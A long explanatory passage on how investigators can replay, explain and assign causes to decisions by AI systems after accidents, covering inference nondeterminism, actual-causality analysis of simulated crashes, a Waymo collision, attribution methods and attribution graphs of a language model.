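The slowdown is much greater on some workloads. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on a server that produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* instead proposes generating text quickly with ordinary kernels and then recomputing it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last matching one and continues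 from there. More than half of the requests needed no such correction, and only requests that must be repeatable require the extra computation. This would make it practical for a safety-critical service to request repeatable answers just for the decisions that an investigator might need to replay.

Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and keeps the ordinary kernels. Padding suits a busy server better than a system with a single user, where nearly all the work goes into dummy entries. The CoRun researchers tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens each, whereas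 the answers about Feynman did not diverge until the 103rd token. But they checked that the probabilities matched exactly, which is stricter than comparing text, and they offer a proof that assumes hardware, kernels and number formats stay the same.

A server can also vary in ways unrelated to batch size, such as splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing results saved from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several of these variations in *Vosti*. In one test, they generated an answer token by token, gave the finished text to a fresh copy of the system, and compared the scores from the two runs at each position. An investigator with a transcript would do much the same. The table shows how many of 384 comparisons matched in every bit.

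| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, standard | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 384 | 5 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

The vLLM and SGLang figures are for one common set of attention kernels, and some change with another set. The researchers wrote their own system, Vosti, so that they could prove mathematically that its results do not depend on how the server schedules its work. It ran faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than standard vLLM or SGLang. Most of the mismatches are probably too small to matter to someone studying what a model registered about a scene. They matter when the decision was nearly a tie, because the replay may then produce the other decision. An operator who relies on a "deterministic" setting should therefore test it with the model in question.

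Cankaya proposes to avoid the slowdown by recording the batch size at each step, which takes one integer, and recreating it during replay. This suits accident investigation because it adds almost no overhead unless something goes wrong. Cankaya acknowledges that on a server that mixes new prompts with answers in progress, the record must also include the length and stage of each request. The Vosti results suggest that it should also include any reuse of saved results. With standard vLLM, only 3 of 14 comparisons on each model matched when the server reused part of an earlier computation.

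None of these methods makes different chips produce the same results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs round differently inside their multiplication circuits, in ways the company has not officially documented. One solution is to compute with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results across different hardware using this method.

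Reproducing a decision is easier on a car's own computer than on a shared server. If the car's network processes the same number of images at every step, the batch size never changes, and Gond and colleagues observe that most kernels add numbers in the same order when the input size stays the same. Timing between components remains a problem, as does *autotuning*, in which the software tries several kernels and keeps the fastest. Two cars with the same software could use different kernels, so the decision record should include the ones each car selected.

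### The deployed model

Companies rarely deploy a network in the form in which they trained it. To make it run faster or fit on a smaller chip, engineers alter it in three main ways:

- *Quantisation* stores the weights with less precision. If the available values are 0.04 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.12.
- *Pruning* removes weights that seem to contribute little, often by setting them to zero.
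- *Compilation* translates the network into instructions for a particular chip and merges operations to save time. Cankaya describes a compiler that combined a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, so that the chip rounded once instead of twice.

The deployed model may score almost as well on average as the original trained model and still differ from it in the case under investigation. Suppose the original assigns 0.904 confidence to Molly being a pedestrian, and the quantised version in the car assigns 0.897. With a threshold of 0.9, only the original labels her a pedestrian. Investigators who tested the original would wrongly conclude that the car had recognised her.

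In Cankaya's comparisons, the number format changed the results more than any other factor, followed by the choice of attention kernels and then the type of GPU. The program that runs the model can also change the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Part of the spread came from default settings, which engineers can correct, and part from rounding. In Verma's own tests, changing only the attention kernels within one program altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

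To run the same decision again, a company has to keep a copy of the compiled model that was running, together with its settings and the versions of the software around it. The original weights and source code are not enough, because compiling them again with a newer compiler can change the arithmetic. The company should make this copy before its next update replaces the version involved in the accident.

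### When exact replay is impossible

Often some part of the record will be missing, such as the batch size, the timing of messages or the original hardware. Investigators can still run the system many times and count how often it does the same thing. If an action has probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

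For an action with a 1% chance, 299 runs give 1 − 0.99^299 = 0.95. Rarer actions need proportionally more runs.

| Chance of the action on each run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same arithmetic applies when the action never appears. After 299 runs without it, investigators can be 95% confident that its rate under the test conditions is below 1%. That may not be very reassuring, because a fleet that meets the situation 10,000 times a year could still fail nearly 100 times.

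The test conditions have to vary as they did in service. An investigator who sends the Feynman prompt 299 times to an idle server, one request at a time, will probably get the same answer every time, because the batch size never changes. That result would be strong evidence of consistency on an idle server, but not under load. Even under a load like that of the 2025 experiment, where "New York City" appeared in 8 of 1,000 answers, an investigator who stopped after 100 runs would have a 45% chance of not seeing that answer.

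Failure to reproduce an action is also ambiguous. The action may be rare, or the investigators may have the wrong software version or have lost some stored state. They can check by comparing the early part of each run with the record. If the outputs already differ at the first step, before small rounding errors can build up, the setup is probably wrong. With a car, once a run brakes earlier than the real car did, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen, and the engineers need a simulator to continue.

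Repeated runs measure how often a system makes a particular decision. If Molly's car brakes late in three runs out of 100, the engineers know that the software can brake late, and that the true rate is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. This helps them decide whether to take other cars off the road. But it doesn't establish why the car braked late on the day, because the late runs may have had a different cause, for instance a dropped frame instead of a rounding difference. The engineers can start with the runs that most closely match the values the car logged before the collision, and the more values it logged, the more wrong explanations they can rule out.

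## Finding which conditions caused the outcome

Investigators have to change the recorded scene and run the system again to learn which conditions in it led to the accident, because replay and repeated runs leave the scene unchanged. They usually apply the "but for" test, which courts also use. Under this test, a condition caused the accident if the accident would not have happened without it. The engineers in Molly's case used the test when they changed her coat to a pale one and found that the car stopped in time.

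The but-for test fails when two conditions would each have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose that Molly wore a dark coat and the nearest street lamp was out, and that either condition alone would have delayed the label "pedestrian" too long. If the engineers change only the coat or mend only the lamp, the car still hits her, so by the but-for test neither condition mattered. This pattern is called *overdetermination*.

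In a related pattern, *preemption*, one cause acts before another can. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant with bad credit. The lender turns her down because she is a woman and never checks her credit. Had she been a man, the lender would have run the check and turned her down anyway. The but-for test therefore does not count her gender as a cause, even though it was the actual reason for the refusal.

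### A definition of actual cause

*Actual causality* is the study of what caused one particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The most influential account comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation by means of variables and equations that connect them. For Molly's accident, let C = 1 if the coat is dark, S = 1 if the street lamp is out, and L = 1 if the label comes too late. The equation is

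L = 1 if C = 1 or S = 1; otherwise L = 0

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual equation, and the other equations then determine the remaining variables. Setting C to 0 gives Molly a pale coat, but L stays at 1 because the lamp is still out.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, reduced the definition to three conditions. A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

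1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. Some other values x′ for X would have prevented φ, if necessary with certain other variables W held at the values w that they actually had. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X is a single fact and W is empty, this is the but-for test. In Molly's case, changing C or S alone leaves L at 1, but changing both brings it to 0. The dark coat and the broken lamp together are therefore an actual cause, and each is part of it. If the car had been late only when both were present, each would have been a cause by itself.

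Finding the cause of Alice's refusal requires holding the variables in W fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, because the lender never ran one. If that fact stays fixed and her gender changes, the lender grants the loan, so her gender caused the refusal. Her bad credit did not cause it, because the lender would have refused her even with good credit.

### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

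Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, apply this theory to simulated cars that a neural network steers around obstacles. Each obstacle is a variable with two values, present or absent. The outcome is whether the car crashes in the same way as before, which in their tests means on or close to the same obstacle. They distinguish two kinds of explanation:

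- A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone.
- A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene avoids that crash.

"Minimal" means that the set contains nothing superfluous. A scene can have several minimal sets, of different sizes. In one of their examples, the car crashes into obstacle 6:

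| Change to the scene | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Keep only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Keep only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Remove 3 | Yes |
| Remove 1 and 3 | No |
| Keep only 1 and 3 | No |
| Remove 6 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, so an engineer who wants more examples of the failure can keep those three and vary everything else. But removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, even though they could not cause the crash by themselves.

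Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the collision, but only because it is the obstacle that the car hit, just as removing Molly from the road would have saved her. Yaacov and colleagues therefore kept that obstacle in place in their experiments. An accident investigator would similarly have to decide which conditions somebody could have changed.

Sufficient explanations for such systems come from an earlier paper by much the same group, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026). It examined 32 simulated crashes with between 6 and 15 obstacles and found that the smallest sufficient explanation typically contained two or three obstacles. The explanations include only obstacles that the car's sensors observed, because an obstacle further down the track that the sensors had not detected cannot have influenced the car.

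To grade the conditions, Yaacov and colleagues use the *degree of responsibility*:

responsibility of a condition = 1 ÷ (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it)

A condition that belongs to no necessary explanation scores 0. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't change the outcome, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does, so obstacle 3 has a responsibility of 1/2. Obstacle 6 scores 1. The measure comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which illustrates it with elections. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter on the winning side of an 11–0 vote a responsibility of 1/6, because six of them would have had to vote the other way to reverse the result. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side scores 1. Responsibility has no moral or legal meaning here.

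### How the search works

A scene with 19 obstacles has 524,288 possible subsets, and testing each one takes a simulation. Yaacov and colleagues use estimated responsibility to decide which to try first:

1. Simulate the original crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that the search may remove.
2. Remove random groups of these obstacles (50 groups in the main tests) and simulate each altered scene.
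3. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller such group.
4. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
5. Return to the original scene and remove obstacles in order of score, highest first, until the outcome changes.
6. Search the removed obstacles for a smaller group that is also enough.

Suppose that, with obstacle 6 fixed, the random groups in step 2 include {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3}, and removing either group avoids the crash. Step 3 discards the larger group. Obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2, and step 5 removes them before the lower-scoring obstacles.

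A poor estimate slows the search but doesn't invalidate the answer. In the worst case, step 5 removes every obstacle it is allowed to remove, which the researchers assume would avoid the crash. Step 6 then takes a lot of computation, because ten removed obstacles have 1,024 subsets.

### Results in two simulators

The researchers tested the method in LiteRacer, a simple simulator, and MetaDrive, a more realistic one. They generated 100 crashes on each of 15 tracks, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive one in every setting, but the reduction varied greatly. On one wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it needed 66 simulations instead of 300, while on a curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, it needed 324 instead of 340.

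They then used the explanations to look for counterfactuals, scenes as close as possible to the original in which the car avoids the crash. Their program spent a third of its runs finding necessary explanations and the rest shifting only the obstacles in them. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an existing method that learns from passing and failing runs where to search. Random changes succeeded every time in LiteRacer, as did the new method, so success rates there reveal little. MetaDrive was harder:

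| MetaDrive road | Simulation runs allowed | Necessary explanations | Random changes | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 200 | 89% | 80% | 68% |
| Curved | 300 | 92% | 85% | 70% |
| Straight | 200 | 80% | 44% | 36% |

Each percentage is an average over 100 crashes. With 400 runs, the new method had the highest success rate in every MetaDrive setting. It also usually changed the scene less. On a short, narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, its average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. On the same track with 15 obstacles, 400 runs took an average of 11 minutes with the new method, 11 with random changes and 18 with DeCaF. On the curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, the times were 15 minutes for the new method, 13 for random changes and 21 for DeCaF.

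In these tests, success means avoiding the original failure. Under the researchers' definition of a necessary explanation, a car that avoids obstacle 6 but then hits obstacle 9 still counts as a success. Anyone using the method to prevent accidents should also check that the car finishes the course.

### When a small change is enough

Treating each obstacle as present or absent can hide what mattered most. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash for which obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are the only sufficient explanation. But removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 or 9 would have prevented the crash, so all five get the same responsibility score of 1.

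This result also shows that adding obstacles can prevent a crash. The car crashes when only obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are on the track, but avoids that crash when every obstacle except 0 is present. Some of the other obstacles must therefore cause it to take a safer path, which obstacle 0 then blocks or alters. An investigator who has found a sufficient explanation cannot assume that the remaining conditions had no effect.

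The researchers solve this by letting obstacles move and measuring how far the scene has to change. If *d* is the distance between the original scene and the nearest altered one that avoids the crash, responsibility becomes 1/(1 + *d*). Obstacle 8 scores 0.90, a distance of 0.11, and obstacle 0 scores 0.36, a distance of 1.78. These are estimates from 200 random samples. In Molly's case, engineers could use a similar measure to find how much brighter the street would have had to be, which is more useful than knowing that daylight would have saved her.

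### A real collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Police reported no injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the car's speed at about 17 mph (27 km/h) before it braked and under 6 mph at contact. The company said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

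That counterfactual changes only the driver. It may well be right about reaction times, but it doesn't address whether any driver should have been going 17 mph there. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. By a rough calculation, if the car had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the point of contact.

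Waymo and the regulator could therefore agree on all the recorded facts and still identify different causes, because they vary different conditions. Halpern and Pearl accept that, under their theory, a causal claim holds only relative to a particular model. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives a hypothetical example of a lawyer contesting the choice of model in court. The definition itself is also open to challenge, since *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on it. Investigators would be harder to accuse of choosing a convenient answer if they fixed the list of variables before running any simulations and reported every minimal explanation they found.

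They also have to decide what counts as the same outcome. For a crash on a test track, it may be enough to know which obstacle the car hit. In Santa Monica, Waymo's argument depends entirely on the difference between 6 and 14 mph, which a variable with only the values "hit" and "missed" would not record.

### From simulated obstacles to evidence

The tests by Yaacov and colleagues use stationary obstacles, but in traffic, a change to one road user's behaviour affects the others. Researchers often simplify these interactions. In the crash simulations of *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does. This is reasonable for the last second before a collision, but less so for a simulation in which the automated car starts braking five seconds earlier. Errors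 in the simulated sensors can also hide a cause. If a simulator draws a dark coat with more contrast than a real camera would record, the coat will appear irrelevant to the outcome.

Before investigators use a simulator to test altered scenes, it should reproduce the accident as it happened, including any intermediate values in the log. This check can rule out a bad simulator, but it does not guarantee that the altered scenes are accurate.

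Yaacov and colleagues also assume that the scene is the only source of variation, so one run per scene is enough. That assumption may fail for a non-deterministic system. Suppose that removing an obstacle lowers the chance of a crash from 97% to 50%. A single run without the obstacle could then make it look decisive or irrelevant by chance. Running each altered scene 29 times would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash if crashes still happen in one run out of ten. A search of 66 scenes would then need 1,914 runs, which would take about an hour in LiteRacer but could take far longer in a detailed simulation of a real car.

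Even perfect simulation and exact replay do not show how the network reached its decision. In the example with obstacles 1 and 3, either obstacle could complete the set that caused the crash, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. The car may have swerved because of obstacle 1, while obstacle 3 was only a backup cause, like Alice's bad credit. The causal model cannot distinguish the actual cause from the backup because it has no variables between the obstacles and the crash. Logged values such as the planned path could supply some of these variables. If the controller is a single network that produces no such values, investigators have to intervene on its internal activity as well as on the scene.

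## Explaining the inside of an opaque model

An end-to-end network may turn a camera image into a braking command without any intermediate step that a person can read. Researchers have developed two kinds of tool for such networks. *Feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its influence on one output, and engineers can use it without understanding the intermediate steps. *Mechanistic interpretability* examines those steps.

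### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A *saliency map* colours an image according to how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. Engineers make one as follows:

1. Run the network on the recorded image and pick one output, such as the score for "pedestrian".
2. Calculate how much that score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter.
3. Colour each pixel by the size of the change.

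Step 2 calculates the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a linear formula, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the two weights. If S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

A network's gradient differs from image to image and measures only the effect of tiny changes. If the score is already at its maximum, brightening a pixel may not change it, so the map can be faint where the evidence was strongest. *Integrated gradients*, a related method, avoids this by starting from a blank image, fading in the real one and adding up the gradients along the way.

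*LIME* works on any model that engineers can run, even if they can't see its weights:

1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Make many copies with different patches hidden, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible.
5. Use the coefficients of the formula as the scores.

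*SHAP* is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the players are the input features. Imagine adding them one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

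Here v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. An image of 50 patches has more than 500 trillion such sets for each patch, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the values from a sample. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values.

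### Camera, radar and a phantom obstacle

Suppose that an automated car brakes hard on an empty road and a lorry runs into the back of it. The camera and the radar had both wrongly reported an obstacle, and either report would have been enough to trigger braking. Let v be 1 if the car brakes and 0 if it does not. In half of the possible orders the camera comes first and raises v from 0 to 1. In the other half the radar has already triggered braking, and the camera adds nothing:

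camera's score = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The radar also scores ½, although removing either report alone would have changed nothing.

If the network had instead needed both reports before it braked, each sensor would again score ½, because it would contribute everything when it came second and nothing when it came first. But the lesson for safety would be different. Repairing the radar alone would have prevented the crash if the network needed both reports, but not if either was enough. The other methods treat the two networks as follows:

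| Score for each sensor | Either report is enough | Both reports are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ | 1 |

For the gradients, the reports C and R can take any strength from 0 to 1. The braking score is C + R, capped at 1, when either report is enough, and C + R − 1, with a minimum of 0, when both are needed. The LIME scores assume that hiding a sensor in a copy cuts that copy's weight to a quarter. If all copies had equal weight, LIME would give both sensors a score of ½ in both networks, so an engineer's choice of weighting can determine whether the explanation distinguishes the two networks.

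Shapley values and integrated gradients are both *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the total change in the output. They are also *linear*, so if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that complete and linear methods can give a feature the same score in a model whose output rises with that feature and in one whose output falls with it. Investigators who want to know what would have happened without the radar report should therefore remove it and run the network again.

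### Testing whether the scores are faithful

Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known tests of saliency maps in 2018. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output end. A faithful map should change completely as the network loses what it has learned.

Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients of a late layer. Two popular variants, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the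 original pattern almost at once.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, can produce similar pictures. A map that outlines Molly is therefore weak evidence that the network used her outline.

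A method that fails these tests may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. The earlier result had depended partly on the choice of images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to detectors, the networks that give a modular car its list of objects.

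The methods also disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k*

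The overlap between two methods' top features can be misleading when there are few features. On data about criminal defendants, the comparison used the top five of seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Stricter measures are more informative. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked image patches in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001.

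Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as the camera and radar scores show. It is harder to decide which to believe. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose. A carmaker and a claimant could each present the method that supported their case.

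### What newer tests have found

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers still have no correct attribution to compare a method's results with. They usually rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.

Some methods do well on such tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied five attribution methods to 100 inputs for a small text model. Deleting the words that LIME or KernelSHAP ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than deleting random words or the words ranked highest by the effect of removing each one alone. One task was clinical triage, where the model judged whether a case was an emergency. Removing words one at a time may have worked less well for the same reason as removing a single sensor, since a symptom described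 twice remains in the input when either mention is deleted. But the test favours LIME and KernelSHAP because both compute their scores by hiding parts of the input.

The result of a deletion test also depends on its settings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists several that can change it, including the size of the patches and what replaces them. A grey square in the middle of a scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the square instead of to the missing tissue. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which covers flood detection from radar images, warns that scores shift with such settings and that methods can agree and still be wrong.

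An explanation of one model may not hold for another that makes the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different kinds of model on 20 datasets. When two models made the same prediction, their three most important features differed in at least one place 76.8% of the time, and in 8.0% of cases they had none in common. Investigators therefore can't explain a crash by applying SHAP to a simpler substitute model that also fails to brake.

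Correlated inputs make this worse, and a car's camera and radar readings are correlated because both respond to the same objects. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that a ranking of correlated features cannot be both faithful and stable if it ranks every pair. Suppose training can produce two equally accurate networks, one relying mainly on the camera and the other on the radar. A ranking of every pair has to put one sensor first. If it is stable, it is the same for both networks, so it is wrong for one of them. An investigator who has the exact network from the crashed car can give up stability and still explain that car. The result is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants one ranking to cover every retrained version.

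### Reading and changing what happens inside

Mechanistic methods work on a network's *activations*, the values it computes between input and output. Investigators can recover these values after an accident by replaying the computation exactly.

The simplest method is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. To find out whether Molly's car had registered a person, engineers could collect thousands of other scenes, label each by whether it contained a pedestrian, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations at one layer. They would then run the probe on the replayed accident. If it found a pedestrian 2.5 seconds before impact, the information was probably in the network by then. But as Gurnee and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does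 not use.

*Activation patching* tests for use. It is an intervention of the kind Halpern and Pearl define, applied inside the network:

1. Run the network on the altered scene, in which Molly wears a pale coat and the car brakes in time, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the recorded scene, but overwrite part of one layer with the saved values.
3. Let the computation continue and see whether the car brakes.

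Suppose the braking score is 0.2 with the dark coat and 0.9 with the pale one, and that overwriting one part of a layer raises the dark-coat score to 0.85. That part then accounts for (0.85 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 93% of the difference. Overdetermination is a problem here too, because if two routes through the network could each produce the decision, blocking one of them does not change it.

Patching locates the difference but doesn't show what it represents. Looking at single neurons often doesn't show this either, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the activations using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. These units, called *sparse features*, often correspond to concepts that a person can name.

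Applying attribution to sparse features has had limited success. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features with the measured effects of changing those features. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the strength of the effect and did not reliably predict its direction. An investigator using them would have some idea of which features mattered but could not rely on them to tell whether each feature had made the outcome more or less likely.

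### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how sparse features influence one another and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by Anthropic, their employer. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had worked out the state first or had memorised a link between the two cities.

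They proceeded in four stages:

1. They trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million sparse features took the place of many of the original neurons.
2. For this prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. The contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, so an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contribute 2.
3. They discarded the features and connections with little effect on the output.
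4. They looked at other texts that activated each remaining feature, gave it a label, and grouped features with similar meanings.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

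This graph describes the replacement model, which might not work in the same way as the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the activity of the feature groups in the original model:

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
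| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The last result is the most convincing, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

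### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in those examples they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An accident investigator has to explain a particular accident and cannot switch to an easier one if the method fails.

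The replacement model is one source of error. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the replacement's features failed to reproduce 21.7% of the activity they were meant to replace in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a normalised measure. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or highly confident, so this figure does not apply to ordinary text.

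To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction for each discrepancy, which makes the output match exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence later features but have no explanation of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a jumbled-letter request for malware, error nodes made up almost all of the part of the graph that covered the request. The researchers suggest that the replacement model works poorly on text unlike its training data. That is a serious weakness for accident investigation, because unusual inputs often cause accidents.

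The graphs also treat the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as given. In one example, the model answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature marking B as correct, but did not show how the model had identified the right date. In a driving network that uses attention, a similar graph might show that information about a parked van reached the braking decision without showing why information about the child beside it did not.

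By default, the graphs show only active features. If Molly's car failed to brake because a "pedestrian" feature stayed inactive, the graph would not show it. Ameisen and colleagues found some inactive features of interest by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin. Engineers could compare the dark-coat and pale-coat scenes in the same way, but only after finding that contrast.

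Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs against the original model and found them reasonably accurate over short distances. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the earlier feature off. But when they made the same change in both models and followed it through many layers, the effects diverged considerably.

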